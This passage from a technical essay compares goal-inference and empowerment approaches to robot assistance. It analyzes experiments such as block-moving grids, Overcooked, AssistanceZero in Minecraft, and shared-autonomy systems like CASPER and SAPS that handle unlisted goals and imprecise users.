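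Even taken at face value, the theorem implies only that the average reward is at least (*e*/β)√𝓔. Suppose β is 10 and rewards run from 0 to 1. If effective empowerment 𝓔 rises from 1 to 4 (in natural-logarithm units, where a bit is 0.69), this lower bound rises from 0.27 to 0.54, but the actual average could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without contradicting the theorem. The bound also falls as β rises, so the guarantee is weakest for people who choose well.

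The larger limitation is that *J* is an average over goals. Myers and colleagues say that the distribution could represent uncertainty about one person or a population with different aims. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which adapts the theorem to programs built on language models, also presents it as a bound on reward averaged over goals. Suppose five people, each with a different goal, are at the two doors, and the robot's choice is final. If it opens R, four of them reach their goals and the fifth never does, so the average is 0.8 even though the fifth person gets zero. The theorem does not rule this out, so it provides no guarantee for a particular person with a particular goal.

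Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that the flat distribution is more than a convenience for the proof. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) study the original, maximized kind of empowerment for an agent acting on its own behalf. They prove that high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a reward function revealed later if there are finitely many states and the distribution of rewards favors no direction. Without the second condition, an empowered state may offer no ability to adapt. For example, if someone only ever cares about the place behind L, the four places behind R add bits of empowerment but are of no use to that person.

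Ji and colleagues also show that the guarantee fails when states are continuous, even if the reward varies smoothly. Someone who can choose among a million distinguishable positions within one centimeter has about 20 bits of empowerment, but hardly any goal depends on which one they choose.

A worst-case result from Eysenbach and colleagues gives a robot no reason to open R, though a defender of empowerment might cite it to argue that empowerment prepares for the worst case rather than assuming a flat distribution. They prove that, among the behaviors an agent could start from, the mixture that maximizes mutual information is the best preparation for a reward function chosen by an adversary, under an idealized model of how the agent then learns. But the result compares starting points within one fixed environment, and an assistant changes the environment. The worst-case loss in their theorem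 equals the maximum mutual information, so it is higher with R open than with L open, because there are more places the person might want.

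## Very large goal sets

One of Du and colleagues' arguments for empowerment is that inferring a person's goal is hard when there are many potential goals. This claim combines three difficulties: the system may be unable to compute a value for every goal, may get too few inputs to tell the goals apart, or may act badly while it is still unsure. The number of goals affects each difficulty differently, and sometimes hardly at all.

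Identifying one of 8 equally likely goals takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, while identifying one of 10⁴⁰⁰ takes about 1,329 bits. A push in one of four directions provides at most 2 bits. With 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, a system that had to identify the goal before helping would be useless, because the person would have to push at least 665 times before getting any help.

A system seldom needs to identify the user's exact goal to give useful help. If a plate holds 64 peas, half to the left of the fork and half to the right, identifying the intended pea takes six bits of information, while moving toward the correct side takes one. The system needs more information as the fork gets closer, but the person keeps steering in the meantime. Doubling the number of peas on each side adds one bit to the information needed to identify the pea, and that bit matters only at the end of the movement.

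### Computing, telling apart, acting

Hindsight optimization averages the cost-to-go over all goals, but a system can estimate that average from a sample when there are too many goals to list. If the cost-to-go has a standard deviation of one step across goals, a random sample of 1,000 goals gives the average to within about 0.03 steps, whether the full set has a million goals or 10⁴⁰⁰. The system still has to plan for each sampled goal. It also has to draw the goals from its current belief, which is difficult if they have nothing in common.

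How hard it is to tell goals apart depends more on how much their best actions overlap than on how many goals there are. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with only two goals. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The next block can go on top or at the side if the person wants an L, but it has to go at the side if they want the other shape, so a block at the side fits both goals.

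Suppose the robot assumes that the person always makes a move that is best for the task, and chooses at random if two are equally good. A block at the side then has a probability of 1 under the other shape and ½ under the L. If the robot's belief in the other shape was *b*, it becomes

2*b* / (1 + *b*)

A belief of 0.25 rises only to 0.4, so the L is still more likely and the robot completes it. If the person places the block on top instead, the robot also completes the L. Whenever *b* starts below one third, the person cannot get the other shape.

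To remedy this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that people choose actions partly to be understood. Someone who wants the L would place the block on top, because that move rules out the other shape, so a block at the side suggests the other shape. They prove that when goals and actions pair up this way, the robot learns the goal in one step. Hindsight optimization assumes that the goal will be known at the next step, which is usually optimistic but is exactly right here. However, one step can't distinguish more goals than the person has actions, so the remedy can separate a few overlapping goals but can't identify one of 10⁴⁰⁰ at once.

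When an assistant acts while unsure of the goal in a helper-action problem, Fern and Tadepalli proved that the average number of rejected proposals can be limited to the entropy of the goal distribution in bits. This limit is 3 for 8 equally likely goals and 1,329 for 10⁴⁰⁰, which is too high to be reassuring for a user building a house of 250 blocks. But if one goal has a probability of 99% and 10⁴⁰⁰ others share the remaining 1% equally, the limit is only 13.4.

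The limit doesn't apply when the person can't ignore a mistake. The next experiment has far fewer than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, but its robot can make a mistake that the person can't undo.

### The block-moving grid

Du and colleagues tested their claim on the grid where a robot moves blocks for a simulated person. The person always takes the most direct step toward a goal cell hidden from the robot. The person starts in a corner behind two blocks in one scenario, and in the center with a block on each side in the other.

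One robot inferred the goal from the person's moves, using a goal set that contained either two cells or every cell in the grid. Du and colleagues also tested two-cell sets that lacked the true goal. They ran 100 trials per condition with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of steps in the successful trials.

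| Robot | Person in the corner | Person in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidate goals | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance in place of empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Oracle that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

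Goal inference was as reliable as empowerment, and faster, when there were only two candidate goals. When every cell was a candidate, it failed half the time in the center. A large goal set did about as badly as a small one that lacked the true goal, because the differences between 90% and 92% and between 50% and 55% could easily be due to chance with 100 trials per condition.

The step counts are misleading because they leave out failed trials. In the center, inference over every cell averages 2.27 steps, so it looks faster than every method except the oracle. If each failed trial counted as 1,000 steps, its average would be about 501, while empowerment's would still be 4.8. Speed can be compared fairly only between methods that always succeeded. Of these, inference with two candidates averaged 2.57 steps in the center and empowerment averaged 4.8.

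The number of goals can't fully explain the failures, because every cell was a candidate goal in both scenarios, yet the failure rate was 10% in one and 50% in the other. Direction may account for some of the difference. From a corner, all the goals lie in roughly the same direction, so moving either block helps with most of them. From the center, the goals lie on all sides, so a robot that assigns them equal probability has no reason to prefer one block to another.

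It is also unclear how good the inferring robot was. The paper by Du and colleagues describes it in one sentence: it keeps a probability for each goal and updates it after each of the person's actions. One reviewer asked how exactly it did this. The description also doesn't specify whether the robot averages costs over its belief, as hindsight optimization does, or acts on the most likely goal. Both of the paper's test environments also suit empowerment because, as another reviewer pointed out, having more reachable states in them directly raises the chance of reaching the goal.

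### Could inference recover from a blocked goal?

In the failed trials, the robot had put a block on the true goal, and the person stood waiting beside it. The large goal set made this mistake more likely, but the trials failed only because the robot never corrected it.

A better user model should be able to correct it by treating standing still as evidence. A person who wants a free cell walks toward it, so waiting beside a block suggests that the goal is underneath. Suppose the robot starts by giving the blocked cell a 1% probability of being the goal. Suppose also that, at each step, the person waits there 90% of the time if it is the goal and 5% of the time if it isn't. One wait raises the probability to 15%, a second to 77% and a third to 98%. The robot would then move the block, 997 steps before the trial timed out.

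Real people also stop to think or to answer the phone, so each wait would be weaker evidence. Even if waiting were only twice as likely when the goal is blocked, seven waits would make the blocked cell more likely than all the others together. This inference works because the person moves independently of the robot. When they share control of an arm, a pause may instead mean that the person approves of the arm's motion.

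A penalty for blocking moves would help less. The robot's costs should already include some penalty, since a person can't reach a cell with a block on it. But hindsight optimization assumes that the robot will know the goal at the next step and can then move the block off immediately. With 24 equally likely goals and one step to undo the mistake, the expected cost of covering a cell is 1/24 of a step, or about 0.04 steps. If the person will actually stand there until the trial ends, the expected cost is about 42 steps.

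A designer could raise the penalty to match. With an even belief, however, every free cell is equally likely to be the goal, so the robot can't use the penalty to choose a safer cell. A higher penalty only makes the robot less likely to move blocks, which may leave the person trapped. The penalty becomes useful once the person's movements make some cells less likely than others. Du and colleagues tested neither remedy, so their results show that one form of inference can get stuck, but not that inference in general fails with many goals.

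An empowering robot doesn't know which cell is the goal either, but it can move a block out of the person's way without further evidence from them.

### More blocks, and a kitchen

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues kept the two-block grid and added harder versions with 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, their method and the 2020 empowerment method reached about the same reward, though theirs learned more slowly. On the harder grids, the 2020 method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while theirs did much better. The goal-inference robot from 2020 also failed on every version except the easiest.

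These grids are harder because they are more crowded, but they don't necessarily contain more goals. One illustration in the paper shows a five-by-five grid with ten blocks and the person in one cell, which leaves only 14 free cells. The experiment is therefore a good test of how well each method copes with obstacles, but it provides little evidence about large goal sets. It also counts against the 2020 empowerment results, because a measure that worked perfectly with four blocks around the person did worse than chance in a more crowded setting.

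Myers and colleagues then used *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant played one cook, working from images of the kitchen, and a program trained to imitate people played the other. The reward-inference baseline recovered a reward from a learned value function. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Reward inference | 2020 empowerment method | Random |
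|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, but reward inference did no better than random movement in two of them, and in Cramped Room it did far worse. An assistant that had learned even roughly what the cook wanted should be at least as useful as one that moves at random. The baseline must therefore have learned a poor reward or a poor policy, which makes it a weak stand-in for inference in general. It also keeps no belief over possible goals, so it can't choose actions that suit several goals when the right one is uncertain. The cook's aim is always to deliver dishes, so the kitchens, like the crowded grids, don't test a large goal set.

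### Ten to the power of 400 houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that inference can handle a huge goal set. In its version of the block-building video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. The space has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (including air), and there are more than 20,000 possible actions. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate that there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work of this kind.

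Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from rewards. It learned to build known houses easily but was no help when the plan was hidden. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. After much tuning, the best version built 7% of the house. They concluded that learning to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time was too much with such a noisy reward signal.

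AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing how to act. Its neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict the goal and the person's next action, suggest an action for the assistant, and estimate the reward still to come. The goal prediction gives the probability of each block type at each location, which takes 11,000 numbers. Giving a probability for every possible house would take 10⁴⁰⁰.

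That is enough because of how the game is scored. The reward is the reduction in *edit distance*, the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current structure into the goal. Suppose the network gives a location an 80% chance of being stone and a 20% chance of being air. Placing stone there gains one point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong, so the expected gain is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. If the chance of stone were 40% and the chance of air 60%, the expected gain would be −0.2, and the assistant should leave the location empty. Hindsight optimization takes the same average over goals, but here each location contributes separately, so the assistant doesn't have to enumerate the houses.

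To choose an action, the assistant uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, the method by which the program AlphaZero plays chess and Go. It simulates possible futures one at a time:

1. It picks an action for itself, favoring those that have scored well so far, those that the network suggests, and those it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's prediction and works out the resulting state.
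3. It runs the network on the longer history, which gives a new prediction of the goal, and uses the predictions to estimate the reward.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation that it hasn't simulated before, adds the network's estimate of the remaining reward, and updates the scores of the actions that led there.

The assistant ran 100 such simulations for each decision during training and 20 when working with people, about as many as an ordinary graphics card can run in real time. The simulated person reveals a little more about the goal with each action, whereas hindsight optimization assumes that the goal is about to become known. The assistant can therefore learn to wait before placing an uncertain block. Once trained, the network did just as well when it chose actions directly, without the search.

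The assistant also needs a user model to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. Working alone for five minutes, the people finished 42% of a house on average. In the same time, models that maximized reward finished 96% or more, but they predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but finished only 13% to 18%. The best compromise, which used tree search guided by imitation, finished 44%. Assistants trained with the reward-maximizing models did worst, so a large goal set doesn't make the user model less important.

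Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in other ways, using the chosen user model as the builder. One works like autocomplete, doing what it predicts the builder will do next. The other starts from the first and also learns to imitate an expert human assistant. None of the test houses had appeared in training.

| Assistant | Builder's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant | Share of house finished |
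|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90.0% |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated builder about a quarter of the work. Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a skilled human player, in an order that varied between participants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human.

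Participants were most impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removes the others. On the grid, a misplaced block stopped the person from giving any more information, but here the person responds by breaking it, which gives the assistant some of its clearest evidence.

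Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test an empowering assistant, so their study can't show which approach works better with very many goals. It does show that inference can work with a vastly larger goal set than the one it failed with on the grid.

### When size is harmless

The figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ exaggerates how much the assistant has to learn, because the houses are far from equally likely. Most ways of filling the space look like rubble, while the plans came from houses that people had built, with flat floors, straight walls and a roof. Suppose a wall of 40 blocks is equally likely to be all stone or all brick. The two materials can be combined in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about a trillion, but the assistant needs only one bit of information to tell which wall the person wants. When the person places the first brick, a network trained on many walls can raise the probability of brick at the other 39 locations.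 The assistant has to learn these patterns from examples, so it may not do as well on a kind of building it has never seen.

The assistant's objective must also reflect the structure that goals share. A house that is half correct earns about half the points, so the assistant can start with the foundation and leave the decorations until it knows more about what the user wants. Peas on the same side of a plate are similar goals because moving the fork toward one brings it closer to the rest.

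A wall of 1,000 identical drawers has no such structure if the person needs the contents of exactly one and only the robot can open them. Opening the drawer next to the right one doesn't help. If the person can't indicate which one they want, the robot has to open about 500 on average. If each glance the person takes at part of the wall rules out half the remaining drawers, the robot needs ten glances to identify the right one. It can't help until then, and each doubling of the goal set requires one more glance from the person.

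## Goals that nobody listed and users who do not fit the model

With a very long goal set, an inferring system may take a while to find the person's goal, but each useful input still moves the belief toward it. If the true goal isn't in the set, no input can do that. A goal outside the set starts with a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it there whatever the person does. (In Du and colleagues' grid trials, a missing goal and a long list did similar damage, but there the person stopped moving once a block covered the goal.)

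When the true goal is missing from the list, the robot can also become far too certain of a wrong one. Its probabilities for the listed goals must sum to one, so the wrong goals get the probability that should have gone to the true one. Suppose the robot considers only the melon and the grape, each 50% likely, while the person is steering toward a glass of water. Under the user model, their first push has a likelihood of 0.02 if the goal is the melon and 0.005 if it is the grape. Someone who wanted either bite would rarely push that way. But the robot divides each likelihood by the total, 0.025, and becomes 80% confident in the melon. A second push with the same likelihoods raises this to 94%, and a third to 98%. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to this normalization, which keeps the ratio between the likelihoods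 but discards how low both are.

Waiting until the robot is confident does not prevent it from steering toward the wrong goal. *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) describes a blending system in which the robot starts to help when the probabilities of the two most likely goals are more than 30 percentage points apart, and takes its maximum share, 70% of the command, when the gap exceeds 90 points. One push toward the glass already gives a gap of 60 points, and three give 97, so the robot would then be using its maximum share to steer toward the melon.

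How much an unlisted goal matters depends on where it is. If the person wants an unlisted olive between the melon and the carrot, hindsight optimization brings the fork forward correctly and errs only in the last few centimeters. If they want a glass beside the plate, much of the same help is wrong from the start.

### Testing whether any listed goal fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, observe that even methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. A simple way to check is to add a hypothesis called "something else", under which every input is equally likely. If the joystick has eight directions, each then has a probability of 0.125. Suppose the robot gives this hypothesis 10% at the start and the two bites 45% each. After the first push toward the glass, "something else"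 rises to 53% and the melon falls to 38%. After the second, "something else" reaches 89%, and the robot has good reason to leave the person alone.

Bobu and colleagues apply a related idea to physical corrections. In their experiments, a robot arm carries a cup along its own path, and a person pushes the arm to correct it. The robot scores paths by a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the table, and changes the weights after each push. This can go wrong when the person cares about a feature that the score leaves out. Someone may push the arm because it is passing too close to them and lower it slightly in the process. If the score includes the distance to the table but not the distance to the person, the robot learns to carry cups lower.

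To catch such cases, the robot estimates how efficient the push was as a way of changing the features it does track:

β̂ = *k* / (2(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²))

Here *u* is the person's push, *u*\* is the weakest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and *k* is the number of dimensions of the push. With seven dimensions, a push with a squared strength of 10 scores 3.5 if the weakest equivalent has a squared strength of 9, and 0.39 if the weakest equivalent has a squared strength of 1. A person who wanted the arm lower would have pushed down, so a hard sideways push probably had some other purpose. The robot then changes its weights in proportion to the probability that the correction was about something it tracks.

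In the first study, 12 people made single corrections to the arm while it wasn't learning. Corrections to a feature that the robot tracked scored significantly higher than corrections to other features, which mostly scored close to zero. In a second study, also with 12 people, the robot learned as they pushed. When they corrected a feature that the robot didn't track, it stayed significantly closer to the desired path with the new method than with one that learned fully from every push. When they corrected a tracked feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't think the robot was better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is about what one should expect, because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from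 Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

Zurek and colleagues bring the idea to shared autonomy. Their robot estimates how well each goal in its set explains the user's inputs. If none explains them well, the robot gives back control. It can then record how the person does the task unaided, learn the new goal from the recording, and add it to the set. The evidence for the method is a case study and a test with 11 users in simulation.

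*SARI*, a system by Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, starts with no predefined tasks. It learns to recognize and assist with tasks that the user has done before, and a separate network estimates how far to trust that assistance. When the estimate is low, the robot hands control back to the user. The user has to do every new task without help at least once. This matters little for someone who opens the same cupboard every morning, but it means that SARI can't help with a task that never recurs.

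### People who steer differently from the model

An input can also fit badly because the person has trouble producing the right one. User models handle this with a *rationality index*, β, which multiplies the costs in the exponent:

P(*u* | *x*, *g*) ∝ exp(−β × cost of *u* for goal *g*)

A high β means the person nearly always picks the best input, and a β of zero means they push at random. β was 1 in the earlier example with soft costs of 2, 3 and 4, where one left push favored the melon over the grape by a factor of about seven.

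Now suppose a person with a tremor wants the melon, and a β of 0.25 describes their pushes correctly. They push right, toward the grape, 25% of the time. If the two bites started out equally likely, a system that assumes a β of 1 will raise the probability of the grape to 88% after one slip. With the correct β, it would raise it to only 62%. The opposite error, assuming 0.25 for someone who steers precisely, wastes time because the system needs three pushes to reach 80% certainty when one should have been enough.

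Jain and Argall chose the β that best predicted people's goals in a pilot experiment, then used that value for everyone. Applying the same procedure to one person's recordings would give a value for that person, but it would require a calibration session, and probably another whenever the person got tired, became more skilled, or switched from a joystick to a chin control.

They also allow for people who change their minds. Before each update, their system moves 10% of every goal's probability to the other goals. Suppose there are two bites, a melon and a grape, and each push favors one of them by four to one. After five pushes toward the melon, a system without this leak has odds of 1,024 to 1 for the melon and needs six pushes toward the grape to favor it. With the leak, two are enough, but the probability of either bite never rises above about 96%, however long the person pushes toward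 it.

Jain and Argall recruited 12 able-bodied novices to control a robot arm with a three-axis joystick in eight scenes, each with two to four possible goals. To see how hard the inference is for people, they also had the participants watch the robot replay 30 recorded movements, eight of which switched goals partway, and say where it was heading. Jain and Argall report that their method outperformed earlier ones, that using the user's commands as well as the distance from each goal improved the inference, and that the method responded well when people changed goals. However, the user's goal was always among the two to four that the robot considered, so the experiments did not test what happens when it is missing. The participants were also able-bodied and had a good joystick, which makes this a mild test of a user model meant to cope with motor impairments and restrictive controls.

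The two repairs can also interfere with each other. Zurek and colleagues' method treats a very erratic user like one with a new goal, so the robot may withdraw its help from the people who need it most. Lowering β avoids this, but it also makes unlisted goals harder to detect, because a sufficiently clumsy person could produce any input while pursuing any goal. A system with a β fitted to each user could check for inputs that are unusually bad for that person. Someone whose pushes normally scatter would keep their help, while the same scatter from a precise user would suggest an unlisted goal.

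### Using a vision-language model to list the goals

Detecting that a goal is missing prevents some bad help but doesn't provide good help. Recent systems try to add the right goal to the list, using models trained on huge collections of text and images. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who moves a jar of pasta toward both a laptop and a cooking pot. The laptop may be closer, but the user presumably wants to pour the pasta into the pot.

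CASPER represents a goal as a skill and an object, such as "pour" and "the pot". While the user steers, a background process uses a vision-language model to list plausible pairs for the scene, leaving out, for example, placing an object when the gripper is empty. The system then queries a vision-language model several times in parallel for the pair that best explains the recent movement. If enough answers agree, the robot says its guess aloud and the user presses a key to accept or reject it. If the user accepts, the robot carries out the whole skill by itself, then returns control for the next step.

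Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER on a wheeled robot with two arms. The tasks had two to five steps, such as taking a chosen pasta jar from a shelf, driving to a table and pouring the pasta into a chosen container. Liu and colleagues compared CASPER with full manual control, a method that infers the goal from proximity, and the version of Jain and Argall's method that uses only the distance to each object.

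| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 76.4% | 256 s |
| Proximity | 40.3% | 248 s |
| Jain and Argall, distance only | 45.0% | 253 s |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 219 s |

Both of the older methods did much worse than no help at all. They had been designed for grasping, so Liu and colleagues let CASPER choose the skill for them and left them only the choice of object. Even so, they often chose wrongly, in one case pouring pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved toward it. Common sense about what people do with pasta is evidently worth a lot in such scenes. The result says less about joystick evidence, since the version of Jain and Argall's method in the user study ignored the user's commands. (In a separate test on recorded movements, the version that used them did about as well on average.)

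CASPER works with an open set of objects but has only eight skills: picking up, placing, pouring, pushing a door, pressing a button, tapping a card, driving to a landmark and driving to a point near an object. These don't cover wiping a table or preferences about how the robot should move, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For such goals, the normalization problem returns in another form, because the model that interprets the movement is instructed to choose from a list of candidates. If the right goal isn't on the list, several copies of the model may still agree on the same wrong one, so their agreement doesn't show that the list was complete. Requiring the user's confirmation stops the robot from acting on the mistake.

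CASPER is a predict-then-act method. Several participants found it slow, particularly when control passed between them and the robot. One said that the robot sometimes inferred the right goal but failed to achieve it, and left the arm where it was harder to steer.

### Stating the goal and steering the rest

In *SAPS*, the user states the goal in words, so the system doesn't have to infer it. The system uses a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" into robot movements. Such models can handle many tasks but often fail when objects are in unfamiliar places. The user watches and steers whenever the robot goes wrong, and the robot resumes on its own when the user stops steering.

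Its authors compared three ways of combining the two commands while the user is steering. One gives the user full control, and another takes the average. In the third, the robot's share α depends on how well the commands agree:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6*c*))

where *c* is the cosine of the angle between the two commands. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The robot's share is then 99.8%, 50% or 0.2%, so a user who pushes directly against the robot gets almost complete control.

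Fourteen able-bodied people tried the system in simulation, and 13 of them on a real arm. The table gives their success rates.

| Method | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| User alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal average | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| User takes over | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Share depends on agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |

The robot succeeded in only one of twelve attempts on its own, but its help roughly doubled people's success on the real arm, and they steered for less than half the time. Averaging the person's and robot's commands didn't help in simulation, probably because one task required a long movement directly against the robot's command. Equal and opposite commands average to zero, so the arm doesn't move. The paper also includes a case study in which an experienced user with quadriplegia tried the system at home, succeeding at least as often as with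 manual control and in less time. One person can't establish how well a method suits people with motor impairments in general, but few of the other systems here have even this much evidence.

Letting users state their goals in words solves the problem of an unlisted goal only if they can describe the goal and the model has learned movements that fit the description. Users also have to give a new description each time the task changes.

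### Revising the list as the task unfolds

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (September 2026) tries to infer the user's goal without fixing the list of possible goals beforehand. It treats shared autonomy as a *particle filter*, a method that keeps a limited number of weighted guesses about something hidden, in this case the user's goal, and regularly replaces some of them. Ordinary goal inference updates the weights but keeps the same guesses throughout. In the new system, a language model proposes new goals as the scene changes. For example, after the user opens the oven, the model can add putting food in it to the list.

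The language model receives a written description of the scene and a record of goals that the user has completed or rejected. The system asks it many times in parallel for a goal in the form of an action and an object, and puts proposals with the same meaning into one group. To decide how many proposals are enough, it estimates coverage, the probability that the next proposal would fall into an existing group:

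coverage = 1 − *f*₁/*n*

where *n* is the number of proposals so far and *f*₁ is the number that have come up only once. The system stops when coverage reaches 0.95. With 40 proposals, 2 of them one-offs, it is exactly 0.95. The system drops the one-offs and weights the remaining goals by how often the model proposed them. If the other 38 proposals were "open the oven" 20 times, "pick up the sponge" 12 times and "pour the coffee" 6 times, the starting weights are 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

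Next, the system compares the joystick command, averaged over one second, with the movement that it would make for each goal. It multiplies each weight by

exp[β × (cosine + 1)]

and rescales. Suppose β is 2 and the user steers straight toward the sponge, with cosines of 1 for the sponge, 0.2 for the oven and −0.3 for the coffee. The weight of the sponge rises to 0.73 after one update and 0.93 after the second. Once a goal's weight exceeds 0.8, the robot contributes a tenth of the command. No weight may exceed 0.95, which keeps the system from becoming so certain that new evidence no longer matters.

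If every cosine is below zero, meaning that the user's command points more than 90 degrees away from every planned movement, the system treats the goal as missing from its list or its plan for reaching the goal as wrong. The user then has full control, and the language model takes the failure into account in its next proposals. This check can easily miss an unlisted goal, because half of all directions lie within 90 degrees of any given one. If three listed goals lie in unrelated directions, an unlisted goal in a random direction will trigger the check only one time in eight, and even less often with more goals. The robot's small share of control protects the user more than the check does. Even if the robot pushes straight backward as fast as the user pushes forward, the arm still moves forward at 80% of the commanded speed.

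To carry out a goal, the robot needs a skill, a short program that the language model writes from basic commands such as moving to a position. If a goal has no skill, the robot assumes a straight path to the object. The system records how the user completes each task, and the language model uses the recording when it writes or revises the skill.

### Twelve people and three scenes

Twelve people, half of whom had experience with robots, used a joystick to do tabletop tasks with this system, with CASPER, with SAPS and with no assistance. Users told SAPS the goal aloud, while the particle filter inferred it. For the first two scenes, the robot started with suitable skills or, for SAPS, ten extra demonstrations of each task. The third scene was unfamiliar, and the robot had no skills or demonstrations for it. An attempt counted as a success if the user finished within 90 seconds.

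In the familiar scenes, people succeeded more often and finished faster with the particle filter than with CASPER or SAPS. In the unfamiliar scene, they had to steer through the whole task on the first attempt because the robot had no skills yet. By the third attempt, they succeeded every time with the particle filter, compared with about 67% of the time with SAPS. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the particle filter, and one preferred steering alone. Some complained that SAPS resisted their inputs and that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal."

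Success and total time were similar with the system and with direct control, which provides no assistance. The system's clear advantage was that people spent less of that time steering, which may be the more important measure for someone who finds a joystick exhausting. But the participants came from a university campus and had an average age of 22.

Two features of the study probably favor the new system. People repeated the unfamiliar scene three times with the particle filter only, so some of the improvement may come from their own practice rather than from better skills. Also, the original CASPER used GPT-4o, which can interpret images, but in this study both CASPER and the particle filter ran on GPT-OSS-120B. That may help explain why CASPER did so badly here after clearly beating manual control in its own study. Neither this study nor those of CASPER and SAPS included an empowering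 assistant, so they can't show whether a robot that merely widened people's options would have served them better when their goal was missing from the list.

### What a language model leaves out

The coverage estimate describes only the goals the language model tends to propose. If the model keeps proposing the same three, coverage reaches 100% even when the user wants a fourth that it would never propose. As published, the rule would stop after two identical proposals, with only one goal on the list. The system also drops goals proposed only once, so it may discard an unusual goal that the model did propose. The paper lists throwing the mustard and putting the sponge in the microwave as possible but unlikely goals, but some people do microwave a damp sponge to disinfect it. Someone with a habit like this would find that goal missing every day unless the system learned it from the record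 of completed goals.

The effect of delay is harder to judge from the study. The language model runs more slowly than the controller, so the list of goals can be out of date. On a table with a few objects that don't move, an old list is usually still good. In a kitchen where someone else is moving things, the list might include goals for a pan that is no longer there. The objects in the study also had printed markers, so none of the methods had to deal with recognition errors, although the system can run without markers.

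The generated skill may be wrong even when the goal is right. The robot doesn't rewrite a skill while it is running, so a program that grips the oven door too low will keep doing so until the user steers around the mistake, and the correction helps only the next time. A faulty skill can also make the robot infer the wrong goal. The system recognizes a goal by comparing the user's joystick input with the movement it would make itself, so if it would approach the door from the wrong side, a user who approaches correctly will seem to have a different goal.

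## Where help that ignores the goal falls short

Assistance that ignores the goal can't act on a wrong estimate of it, but it may also ignore good evidence about the goal. Because the empowerment bonus of Du and colleagues depends only on the person's current state, someone who has walked ten steps straight toward the kitchen gets the same help as someone who wandered to the same spot. If the robot can move only one box a minute, it may spend that minute clearing the way to the bedroom while the person is heading for the kitchen.

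Du and colleagues concede that general empowerment isn't best when a system can infer the goal accurately. In their grid trials, people trapped in the center reached their goal 2.2 steps sooner on average when the system inferred it from a short, correct list of possible goals. They argue that inference is often inaccurate, so the choice depends on how much a mistake delays the person. If a wrong inference added 20 steps, inference would still be faster on average as long as it failed less than 11% of the time. If it added 1,000 steps, as when a block covers the goal until the trial ends, the limit would be about 0.2%.

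### Goals that close off other options

Reaching a goal often reduces what a person can do next, which is why the Lunar Lander copilot hovered when its bonus had too much weight. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child. The couple can then go to far fewer places on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

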